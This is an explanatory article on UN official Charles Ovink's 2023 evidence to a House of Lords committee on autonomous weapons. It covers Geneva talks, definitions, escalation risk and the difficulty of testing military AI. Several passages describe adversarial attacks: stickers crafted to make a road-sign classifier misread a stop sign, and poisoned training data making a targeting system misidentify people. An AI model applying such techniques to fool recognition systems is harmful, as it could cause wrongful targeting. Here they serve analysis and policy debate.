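# Charles Ovink's evidence to the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, 2023

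## The inquiry, the witness and the UN talks

On 30 March 2023 Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), answered questions from a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. UNODA is the part of the UN secretariat that helps states negotiate over arms. The questions were about artificial intelligence in weapons, above all autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States have never agreed on a definition of AWS, though many researchers use a similar one. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023, the committee urged the Government to keep humans in control of such weapons and to press for international rules on them.

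### The committee

Each year the Lords sets up a few temporary committees, each expected to report on a single subject within about ten months. Members submitted 20 proposals for 2023, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee recommended four of them to the House in *New committee activity in 2023* (2022). One of the four, on weapons, came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, he belonged to the parliamentary network of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Liaison Committee suggested that an inquiry could ask whether the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and its ethical safeguards were good enough, whether existing law was sufficient and how it should change if not, and what stood in the way of an international agreement.

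On 31 January 2023, the House of Lords agreed to a motion that named 13 members to the committee, made Lord Lisvane its chair, gave it power to send for people and papers, and set a deadline of 30 November. Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces the motion from the official record.

Several of the committee's 13 members had worked in defence. Lord Houghton of Richmond had been Chief of the Defence Staff, the most senior officer in the UK's armed forces, and declared interests in six defence and security companies that use AI in their products. Lord Hamilton of Epsom had been a defence minister. Lord Browne of Ladyton had a background in arms control and was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The Bishop of Coventry was also a member. Two specialist advisers, Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, supplied technical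 knowledge, which the members may have needed. The campaign group Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that the whole panel came from the political and military establishment and that some of its members had trouble with the technical concepts.

Some members were also impatient with the expert witnesses. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Lord Houghton called some of them "technical doom-mongers" and said that others seemed to make a living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Lord Hamilton wondered why the committee had heard from so many people from Stop Killer Robots. Neither named Ovink, but Lord Houghton had asked him the hardest questions of the March session, and his later speech helps to explain their tone.

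The committee issued a public call for evidence on 6 March 2023, with a deadline of 10 April. As Computer Weekly reported in *Lords Committee to investigate use of AI-powered weapons systems* (2023), the committee wanted views on whether autonomous weapons could be used safely and reliably, might escalate conflicts, and could comply with international law, and on whether UK policy was adequate. Non-experts were welcome to reply.

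The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK. It numbered its questions in one sequence across the inquiry, with each number covering a topic and its follow-ups. Ovink and two other witnesses answered nine of these, questions 15 to 23. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 7 September shows that the numbering had reached 190 by the end of the thirteenth session, when the procurement minister James Cartlidge appeared with two senior colleagues. *Lords Committee takes evidence on the responsible development of AI weapon systems* (2023), published by UK Parliament, announced that another UNODA official, Christopher King, who headed the office's weapons of mass destruction branch, would appear on 15 June. Where the committee's report agrees with Ovink, dozens of other people may have made the same point.

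### The session of 30 March

Ovink gave evidence at the second public session. A week earlier the committee had questioned two academic lawyers, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, and Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, questions 1 to 14, is largely about definitions and the laws of war. At Ovink's session, Lord Houghton joked that the members could "probably all sit degree qualifications" in ethics and the law, and asked for practical help.

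Ovink gave evidence alongside Yasmin Afina, a research associate at Chatham House, the London foreign affairs think tank, and Vincent Boulanin, who directed the AI governance programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Eleven members attended. Lord Lisvane told the witnesses that they had a little under an hour and a half and that he would do without opening statements. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 30 March is the main record of what they said.

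| Question | Asked by | Subject | First to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Lord Clement-Jones | Benefits and concerns | Ovink |
| 16 | Lord Hamilton | Whether a pause in AI development could work | Ovink |
| 17 | Baroness Doocey | The private sector | Boulanin |
| 18 | Lord Fairfax | Whether an AI arms race is inevitable | Afina |
| 19 | Lord Grocott | How to define AWS | Ovink |
| 20 | Lord Houghton | Human involvement and control | Boulanin |
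| 21 | Bishop of Coventry | Weapons that adapt or learn | Boulanin |
| 22 | Lord Browne | Whether existing law is enough | Ovink |
| 23 | Lord Fairfax | One recommendation to the Government | Boulanin |

When Ovink spoke first, he tended to set out a full position (Lord Clement-Jones called the answer to question 15 "quite a catalogue"). When he spoke second or third, he often endorsed Boulanin and added a point or two, so a short answer on a subject such as human control does not mean that he thought it minor. The three witnesses mostly agreed with one another. None of them came from the armed forces or an arms manufacturer, and almost all the challenges to Ovink's arguments came from the committee members.

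The transcript is titled "corrected", yet its front page carries a standard notice that neither members nor witnesses have had a chance to correct it. Lord Lisvane had told the witnesses that they could check it for factual accuracy, and two of them later added points in footnotes, Boulanin in footnote 1 and Ovink in footnotes 2 and 3.

In footnote 2 Ovink added that the public can see little of how armed forces pursue responsible AI, and that military datasets are much smaller and narrower than civilian ones. An AI trained on a military's records of its own past operations might learn patterns that held only in those wars. In footnote 3 he explained that his term "adversarial action" includes inputs that look normal to a person but are designed to make a machine learning model misclassify them. The committee did not hear these additions at the session, so they are better read as written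 evidence.

The transcript still contains small slips. In Ovink's answer to question 17, it spells out TEVV, a standard abbreviation in this field, as "training, evaluation, verification and validation". The first word should be "testing", as it is in his answer to question 15.

### Whom Ovink spoke for

Ovink faced questions that ranged beyond his field. SIPRI's profile *Charles Ovink* describes him as leading UNODA's work on "Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security". The European Union funds that project, which is aimed mostly at civilian engineers and researchers. According to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025), they often do not know that misuse of their work can threaten international security. An earlier biography, ORF's *Charles Ovink*, lists previous posts at the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific and at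 a UN University institute for development economics. His evidence reflected this background. When asked for a single recommendation to the UK Government, he chose responsible practice throughout the life of an AI system, "including in the civilian space", and did not mention a treaty.

Ovink was also speaking for UNODA, which organises and advises, while the UN's member states negotiate and make the decisions. He said at question 19 that UNODA gives "substantive support" to the group of governmental experts (GGE), the body of state delegates that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. The group's secretariat is part of UNODA's Geneva branch, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. An official in that position cannot easily tell one government that another is wrong.

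At question 20, Lord Houghton described a fully autonomous weapon that had passed constant testing and whose makers could explain everything in it, and asked why anyone should prohibit it. Ovink replied that, coming from the UN, he "would be deferring to member states" on a total prohibition or on the content of any international instrument. Drone Wars UK noted that this answer was careful in *The UK, accountability for civilian harm, and autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Ovink then disputed the premise, calling it "a very big 'if'", and discussed testing and accountability rather than prohibition.

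Ovink was equally cautious about definitions. He reported that states had not agreed on one, and listed the points on which their views seemed to be converging. Boulanin, who worked for a research institute, did offer a definition.

Ovink's evidence combined his own views with those of governments and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. His doubts about testing, for example, were his own. When he reported opinion among governments, he usually signalled it with a phrase like "there is a growing understanding". He also quoted Guterres, who had called for international law to prohibit machines that can take lives without human involvement. But he did not always make clear whose view he was giving. At question 19 he said in his own voice that weapons which function without human control and cannot be used lawfully "should be prohibited", a much firmer position than his deferential answer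 to question 20.

### The talks in Geneva

The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its restrictions are set out in separate protocols, so states can add new protocols as weapons change. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and campaigners hoped for a similar one on autonomous weapons.

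The states in the CCW took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the treaty's review conference made the talks formal and created the GGE, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. SIPRI notes that the sessions planned for April and August 2017 never took place, because some states had not paid what they owed to the convention. The group first met in November 2017, and concluded that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for any weapon they deploy.

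The GGE's members are all the states in the CCW, not independent specialists as its name might suggest. Other states, international organisations, campaign groups and academics may attend. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block an outcome that all the others want.

Its main product by March 2023 was a list of eleven guiding principles, ten from 2018 and one from 2019, which are not legally binding. Among other things, they affirm that the laws of war apply, that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that states should not treat these technologies as if they were human. Ovink told the Lords committee that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and Boulanin warned against anthropomorphising weapons. Governments had accepted both ideas years earlier, though a member who had not read the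 principles could have taken them for the witnesses' personal opinions.

Beyond the principles, the states disagreed sharply. About 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban, according to a US Congressional Research Service count cited by Computer Weekly. A broader group favoured a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully or under human control and regulate the rest. Other governments, including the UK's, held that existing law was already enough. These camps overlapped. In October 2022, 70 states, including the UK and the United States, signed a statement telling the UN General Assembly that the world needed internationally agreed rules on autonomous weapons, including prohibitions and regulations. The UK and the United States were probably able to sign because "rules" need not mean a treaty.

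Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made consensus even harder to reach. That July the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, again cited by Computer Weekly, called regulation "an increasingly remote prospect" and reported that some delegates privately thought the talks might have failed. Ten years of discussion had produced no binding text when Ovink told the committee that the form of any new rules was "still an open question".

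### The law and the UK's position

Most of the legal argument in the session is about international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. Three of its duties come up repeatedly. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack.

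Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to examine, before it adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boulanin told the committee that states need not publish the results of these reviews and that most do not. (Article 36 is also the name of the British campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control".) Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, custom, the principles of humanity and the public conscience still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty rule applies. Ovink raised the clause at question 22 because opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the public conscience rejects them.

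The UK's policy at the time of Ovink's evidence dated from June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy and a companion statement on ethics. The Government regarded international humanitarian law as a robust framework and the most appropriate way to regulate new weapons. It had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, although it had adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" systems. It said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that a system which identifies, selects and attacks targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement".

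The policy depended mostly on that last phrase, and nobody outside the ministry knew how much it ruled out. UNA-UK had already objected to the same wording when the defence minister, Baroness Goldie, used it in the Lords, arguing that a government might find a context in which the appropriate amount of human involvement in an attack was none. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign said that it "could mean almost anything". Lord Houghton, who accepted the policy and wanted to know how to apply it, asked the three witnesses in question 20 what they took it to mean.

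## The risks Ovink named and the problem of testing

Lord Clement-Jones opened the session by asking about the greatest benefits of AWS and the most pressing concerns. In one sentence on the benefits, Ovink said some people argued that such weapons could be more accurate or cause less collateral damage, but that "this has not yet been demonstrated". The rest of his answer was about risks.

Boulanin answered last and listed five advantages that military planners usually cite. An autonomous weapon can react faster than a human operator, which matters in air defence. It can operate where radio links fail or where a crew would be in too much danger. It does not get tired, bored or afraid, so it can guard a perimeter or track a target for weeks. It may be more accurate than an unguided artillery shell and so need a smaller explosive charge. Large numbers of autonomous weapons could also coordinate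 "like a football team" and overwhelm an enemy's defences.

Only the claim about precision conflicts with what Ovink said, and Boulanin hedged it with "potentially". An unguided shell is also a weak comparison, since armed forces already have guided weapons that a person aims. The other four advantages would make a force more effective without necessarily sparing any civilians. Ovink was probably right that nobody had shown a humanitarian gain. Such a gain could still be real, but proving it would require testing that he thought nobody yet knew how to do. His office, UNODA, later heard a similar view. According to its *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, participants gave examples of AI tools that could reduce harm to civilians, but stressed that such benefits "are not automatic".

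### Escalation

On the risk of escalation, Ovink said that AI can sift data quickly and give commanders a better picture sooner. But he said this may also "compress the decision-making timeframe", and so lead to tension and misunderstanding.

Ovink did not spell out every step, but the sequence seems to run as follows. One side becomes able to act within minutes of spotting a threat. Its rival knows this and feels it must decide just as fast. Both have less time to check whether a warning is false or to telephone the other side. Then a drone hits a ship, and nobody can tell who sent it or whether anyone meant it to fire. Each government has to guess, and may retaliate if it guesses wrong. Ovink said his office worried particularly about nuclear-armed states, where such a mistake could be catastrophic.

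Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile will land in ten minutes, software that cuts the analysis from eight minutes to two gives them six more minutes to think. Afina called speed the main advantage of military AI, "especially in the nuclear realm", while accepting the risks that Ovink had described. So Ovink's worry depends on what armed forces do with the time they save. Competition gives them a reason to use it to act first, but Ovink gave no example of this happening and presented the whole concern as a possibility.

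Boulanin corrected the point about attribution, saying that it is difficult for uncrewed systems in general, not just autonomous ones. He added that a state might risk an operation it would otherwise avoid if it thought nobody could trace the robot. Autonomy adds a further doubt because, unlike a remotely controlled drone, an autonomous weapon can attack without somebody giving the order. Even its owner may not know at first why it fired, so others might not believe an honest denial.

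Events since 2023 bear out Ovink's concern about speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were worried about errors in one side's targeting, whereas Ovink was worried about two sides misreading each other. The nuclear concern has also gained support. *Responsible by Design*, from the Hague think tank HCSS, records that the political scientist Michael Horowitz stressed the need for a legally binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons. The committee also took up nuclear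 command in its own report.

### Civilian technology, an arms race and a pause

Ovink based much of what he said about the spread of AI on its being "dual-use", meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. An armed group can buy image recognition or drone navigation developed for ordinary customers and adapt it. At question 21 Ovink said that non-state actors could probably already field a system that selects and attacks a target. Fielding one is harder for governments because they must do so lawfully, while a group that does not care whom it hits can skip most of the testing. A 2025 United Nations document for the General Assembly describes AI-enabled systems as increasingly attractive to both states and non-state actors.

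Afina was less sure that the technology was open to everyone. She said anybody can do AI research at home, but highly advanced systems need computing power, money and staff that only a few companies have. She and Ovink can both be right, since adapting a finished product costs far less than building one. The difference matters for regulation because a government can monitor a few developers much more easily than all their customers.

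Dual use also gives states a reason to fear each other. Ovink warned that even a "scrupulously civilian" AI capacity may look to neighbours like latent military strength. A country that trains engineers and builds data centres for its hospitals and banks could later use them to develop weapons. Its neighbour cannot rule this out, so it prepares for that possibility, and the first country responds to those preparations. Ovink mentioned this "security dilemma" when Lord Fairfax asked whether an AI arms race was inevitable.

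Lord Lisvane invited Ovink to be reassuring about an AI arms race. Ovink replied that he would not call one inevitable, because the world had stepped back from arms races before, but he did not name an example. Afina would not call it inevitable either, although she doubted that states could restrain themselves. Boulanin disliked the term "arms race" and preferred "capability race", meaning a race for data, skilled people and computer chips. He saw this race in American export controls on China. He feared a race to the bottom, with some states fielding unsafe systems just to keep up. Ovink added that companies are harder to regulate when their data and servers are in several countries.

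Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that by August 2026 cheap, semi-autonomous drones were reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East, the Pentagon was calling for a rapid AI transformation, and China was mobilising its industry to become a world-class military power. This looks much like the race Lord Fairfax had in mind. Ovink's appeal to history gave the committee little help in avoiding that race, though these developments do not prove it was inevitable.

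Elon Musk and others had just signed an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Lord Hamilton asked whether such a pause could work. Ovink pointed out that the letter was about general-purpose systems from private companies, not weapons, although advances in one could contribute to advances in the other. He said any pause or international regulation would have to be universal, because there was little to stop anyone from developing or buying AI. Agreement among all states would not be enough without companies, academics and civil society, and there would also have to be real limits on non-state actors.

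Read strictly, that standard rules out almost any pause, and it may be higher than necessary. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, yet it led most of the world's states to give up the weapon. Afina thought that six months was far too short to write safety standards, but she liked the idea of "slow AI", with more time for testing and public debate. Lord Lisvane called it "pie in the sky", because developers had no commercial interest in slowing down. Boulanin observed that military procurement was already fairly slow, partly because of legal reviews.

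### Why ordinary testing may not be enough

Ovink was most specific about testing. In testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), engineers run a system, judge the results, and check that it meets its specification and suits its intended use. Ovink said that developers broadly accept that AI should be reliable, but that it was not clear they had "any proven effective methods" for showing this in systems like autonomous weapon systems (AWS).

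One of his reasons was that the same test may give different results each time. He called such systems "non-deterministic", by which he meant "less predictable and more adaptable". Engineers usually use the term more narrowly, for a system that can respond in different ways to exactly the same input. Many image recognisers give the same answer every time they are shown the same picture. In a field trial, however, the light, dust and camera angle never repeat exactly, and even a small difference in the picture can change the answer, so testers can see varying results from these systems too.

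Variation alone does not make a weapon untestable. Artillery shells scatter too, and testers cope by firing a lot of them. The following illustration is not Ovink's, but it shows how many trials a modest claim can take. Suppose that an army wants to be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5%:

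0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

They therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,700 in all. They need roughly 30,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

Those numbers hold only for conditions like the ones in the tests, and Ovink's next reason was that a battlefield differs from a test range. Three thousand trials without a failure in a desert are hardly any evidence of how a weapon would behave in a snowy town. Developers of civilian AI, by contrast, can often test it in surroundings very similar to those where people will use it. When Lord Houghton asked him to assume a fully tested weapon, Ovink asked what test environment could possibly satisfy the committee that the weapon would behave the same way in battle.

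The committee heard much the same from three scientists on 25 May 2023. Lord Hamilton suggested that only a war would show whether these weapons worked. Muffy Calder, who was one of the committee's advisers, agreed that with any system "we just do not know" until it is out in the real world. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on how people work with AI, added that an enemy will deliberately do things that the system has not seen in training. He proposed picking well-defined tasks and settings, testing the system for those, and using it only there.

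Ovink's remaining reason was that behaviour can change after deployment, because the data or the algorithm changes. In the example above, a software update could mean starting the count again, since the 3,000 trials were of a different system. The Bishop of Coventry asked how a commander could control a weapon that kept evolving. In reply, Boulanin distinguished adapting from learning. He said a weapon can adapt to bad weather or the presence of civilians in ways that its makers programmed and can predict. A weapon that keeps changing its own programming as it takes in new data would need a fresh legal review, he said, and commanders would not want it anyway. He expected any learning to happen between missions, with new tests before the weapon was used again.

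Ovink agreed. The exchange narrows his argument, because an army can remove one source of change by freezing its software. But the enemy can still change its vehicles and tactics, so a system that recognised targets a year ago may miss current ones.

Training data can cause problems even earlier, as Ovink pointed out in his written note about small military datasets. An AI might be trained on one campaign in which most pickup trucks carried fighters, then used in a country where they carry farmers. If the testers take their examples from the original campaign, the system will still pass. Van Diggelen recommended a varied training set and outsiders who look for cases the developers missed. Enemies may also tamper with the data. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton warned that a system trained on corrupted data could take a child with a toy gun for a terrorist. Calder thought it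 increasingly unrealistic for developers to control all their data when they use off-the-shelf components.

### The bayonet and the stop sign

Lord Grocott was not convinced that any of this was new. He said that a bayonet either works or bends, and that people expect any weapon to do what it is meant to do. Afina largely agreed that reliability was an old question. Ovink replied that a soldier can foresee the few ways a bayonet can fail and react to them, whereas an AI system can fail in ways its user would never think of. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) supports him on this, describing AI failures as "distinctly and unpredictably different from human failure modes".

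His example was weaker. He said that very minor changes to the stickers on a stop sign could make a self-driving vehicle read it completely differently, and "that is without any intentional adversarial action". But the best-known experiment of this kind was a deliberate attack. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built an image classifier to recognise 17 kinds of American road sign, and had full access to it. They used an algorithm to work out which black and white patches would fool it from many distances and angles, and shaped the patches to look like graffiti.

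With these stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the laboratory images. The researchers then drove past at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled. It classified the sign without stickers correctly every time. The researchers cropped the images around the sign by hand and did not use a self-driving vehicle.

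Real cars have proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used published methods to try to hide signs from four commercial car models. The attack failed completely in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, probably because the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker therefore has to fool the camera at every moment when it might detect the sign. Yet the attack worked every time against certain functions, so nobody can assume that a commercial product is safe.

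Ovink implied that this could happen by accident, and it might. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a single plain black or white sticker, in the right place, could fool the same type of research classifier. The researchers searched for that place, but a vandal might hit on it by chance. Ovink's broader point about fragile recognition therefore holds, even though he misdescribed the evidence. His later footnote on "adversarial action" fits the original experiment much better than his spoken answer did.

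### Testing methods in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Defense now accepts much of Ovink's case. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components because of their unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opaque models and dependence on training data. Frequent updates add to the problem, as does the difficulty of generalising from particular tests. The guidebook proposes involving testers from the start, writing testable requirements, and using mathematical proofs about software alongside physical trials, but these are only partial remedies.

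The guidebook also shows that Ovink went too far when he told the committee that "all uses of AI" in the military raise concerns about predictability. The American officials had difficulty testing machine learning, but they exempted software that follows rules written by people because ordinary testing methods work for it.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, is still working out how to test autonomous systems and AI. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office acknowledges that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and promises to overhaul test policy and manuals. It wants to rely more on simulation, which must itself be checked against reality. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on what testers lack, DOT&E asks for credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems and for staff who can measure the performance and risk of AI. Meanwhile,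 Schmidt and Guertin (2025) wrote in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that many of the office's most experienced testers were "being shown the door".

AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and choose their own tools and sources, are even harder to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which such agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the methods rest on assumptions that agents weaken. Testers assume, for example, that their evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system. But an agent with a memory can change its behaviour without any update, while the paperwork still lists the version that passed. Each step an agent takes also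 affects the next, so an early variation can alter the whole result, and simple calculations that assume independent trials no longer apply.

Richard and colleagues concluded that existing methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Once the methods mature, testers may be able to support narrower claims that cover a bounded mission and rest on evidence valid for a limited time. The review leaves out older kinds of machine learning, such as the image recognition in many drones, and relies mostly on published literature rather than new experiments. The guidebook is better evidence for those simpler systems, but it is only somewhat more encouraging. Ovink's 2023 doubt therefore still stands, because testers have guidance and some useful techniques but no accepted general method for showing that a weapon that uses machine learning will be reliable in battle.

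### Engineers and the one recommendation

If final tests cannot catch every fault, it makes sense to look at who makes the early choices. When Baroness Doocey asked about the private sector, Ovink said that companies often divide a project so finely that no engineer sees where the work will end up, and that fairly junior staff pick training data and set parameters that later matter a great deal to an army. He gave no example, but a hypothetical one is an engineer who sets a warehouse camera to flag anything that might be a person, because a false alarm there does no harm. The same setting in a weapon could produce false targets.

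Ovink said that civilian programmes for responsible AI tend not to cover this because they concentrate on problems such as biased algorithms in the justice system. He wanted governments to encourage companies to consider peace and security too. As a precedent he offered PRINCE2, a project management method that he believed the British Government had developed. A government agency did issue PRINCE in 1989 and PRINCE2 in 1996, but it had based the original on a private company's method. Ovink also said that the United States had developed its defence principles for AI "last year" (2022), but the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. He may have been thinking of its June 2022 plan for putting them into practice.

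Lord Fairfax asked each witness for one recommendation to the UK Government. Boulanin wanted it to keep pressing in Geneva for clarity on how IHL applies to AWS, and Afina wanted legal compliance built in from the earliest stages of design. Ovink called for responsible practice, which meant making peace and security part of ordinary risk management in AI development. He mentioned PRINCE2 again, saying that Britain was good at spreading this kind of standard and would be building on its own work.

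PRINCE2 is a less close precedent than Ovink made it sound, because it helps the organisation that adopts it to run its own projects. Checks against misuse by strangers mostly benefit other people, so companies have less reason to adopt them unprompted. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has since tried something similar with its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a practical, voluntary guideline for companies.

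## Definitions, prohibition and human responsibility

Voluntary standards for engineers do not settle which weapons, if any, governments should forbid, and a government must be able to describe a weapon to forbid it. When Lord Grocott asked the witnesses at question 19 to define an autonomous weapon system, "the briefer, the better", Ovink replied that it would be difficult to be brief.

Ovink said governments had no agreed definition and disputed whether they needed one. The alternative was a "characterisation", a looser description that negotiators can work from without fixing an exact boundary. He saw views converging on what the wording should contain. It should describe what a weapon can do, centre on autonomy and human control, and be neutral about technology so that it would still cover weapons not yet invented. He warned that, not long ago, people might have accepted reliably beating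 a human at chess as a meaningful definition of AI, and that this definition would now be useless.

### Whether a treaty needs a definition

Ovink said that, as far as he was aware, the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. He was right, although the treaty does define a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The treaty has worked without a definition of the weapon because hardly anyone disputes which objects are nuclear weapons, and inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium. Inspectors could not detect autonomy this way, because two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval, and the owner can change that setting in seconds.

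The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a closer comparison. Many armies owned borderline weapons, and negotiators fought over the definition because it determined which ones they could keep. The final text exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms and meets several other conditions. The CCW's own ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, describes the weapons by what they are designed to do and sets no limit on their power. States can therefore build a treaty around a functional description, as Ovink suggested, but the nuclear example does not show that they can avoid a dispute over which weapons it covers.

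He also warned that a rigid national definition might later stop a country from joining a treaty. The UK's record partly supports him. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent, which fitted hardly any existing weapon. If other states had then agreed on a treaty covering simpler machines, the UK would have had to drop its definition or stay out. But the ministry dropped the definition anyway, without a treaty. Definitions in policy papers are easy to revise, so the danger lies mainly in those that a parliament writes into law. Having no definition also causes a problem, because Parliament cannot check a promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons if nobody has explained what they are. The committee later asked the Government to adopt a definition, and the Government refused.

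### Phalanx and Harpy

Boulanin told Lord Grocott, who wanted a short answer, that an AWS, once activated, can "identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Its users programme in a type of target, such as a category of tank, rather than a particular tank in a particular place. It attacks when its sensors recognise a target of that type. Boulanin still considers it an AWS if a person is watching and can override it.

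Lord Grocott found all this "almost academic" and asked for an existing weapon that came close. Afina could not name one. Boulanin described Phalanx, a gun system that a ship's crew can switch to an autonomous mode when too many missiles or aircraft are coming in at once. He also described Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1990s that is part drone and part missile. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, which may be switched on only briefly, and then destroys the radar.

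Harpy's designers meant it to be fully autonomous, but later versions let an operator steer the weapon or abort the attack. Boulanin took this as a sign that armed forces want to keep some control where they can. They may drop that preference under heavy radio jamming, which he had earlier given as a reason for wanting autonomy.

If Boulanin's definition is right, navies have owned AWS for decades, and a ban on all of them would outlaw guns such as Phalanx, a ship's last defence against missiles, which few governments want. Ovink called Phalanx relatively uncontroversial because it works at sea, where there should not really be civilians. Even so, in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Exempting "defensive" weapons would not solve the problem. When Lord Fairfax questioned the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons,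 Boulanin agreed that it was not very useful for making rules, since an army can use a defensive weapon offensively.

### What the two-tier approach would prohibit

The two-tier approach is meant to avoid this difficulty by prohibiting some AWS and regulating the others. Ovink described it twice, in slightly different words, and at question 20 he quoted a broader demand from Guterres. The committee's transcript therefore contains three versions of what states should prohibit.

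| Version | Weapons to prohibit | Would it cover a weapon that reliably obeys the law with no human operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Ovink, question 19 | Those that work without human control or oversight and that nobody can use lawfully | No |
| Ovink, question 22, reporting "a growing understanding" | Those that nobody can use lawfully | No |
| Guterres, as Ovink quoted him at question 20 | Those that can take lives without human involvement | Yes |

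A weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful, so either of Ovink's versions of the prohibition would mostly confirm existing law. That could still be worthwhile, because soldiers and courts can apply a specific prohibition more easily than a general principle. Most of the new restrictions would come from regulating the remaining weapons, and Ovink mentioned limits on their targets and on where armies may use them. Guterres wanted more than this. He called machines with the discretion to kill "morally repugnant", an objection that applies even if they hit only lawful targets.

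The UN Secretary-General's view did not bind the member states. Ovink said many of them had argued that no weapon with AI or autonomy in its critical functions could make the judgments that IHL requires. Ovink himself claimed only that nobody had yet demonstrated an algorithm that could. Other governments thought that some autonomous weapons could be lawful, and states also disagreed about whether they needed a new treaty.

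Lord Browne inferred that Guterres was worried about weapons that were already within reach. Ovink confirmed this, saying that the technology to select and attack a target existed and that some weapons already in service arguably qualified. By November 2026, AI-assisted weapons had been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), though AI assistance is not the same as full autonomy.

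### Existing law and inconclusive reviews

Lord Browne also asked whether IHL was sufficient. Ovink answered that it applies fully to all weapons, and that the real question was how to put it into practice. Afina was wary of calling the law insufficient, because people might then exploit the supposed gaps. She thought its rules were general enough to cover even futuristic weapons but needed clarification.

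Suppose a commander launches a weapon that will search for tanks for three hours. The rule of proportionality applies, but the commander does not know which tank the weapon will find or who will be near it. IHL does not set a maximum search time. Governments that accept everything Ovink and Afina said about the law could still disagree about whether military manuals or a treaty should settle such questions.

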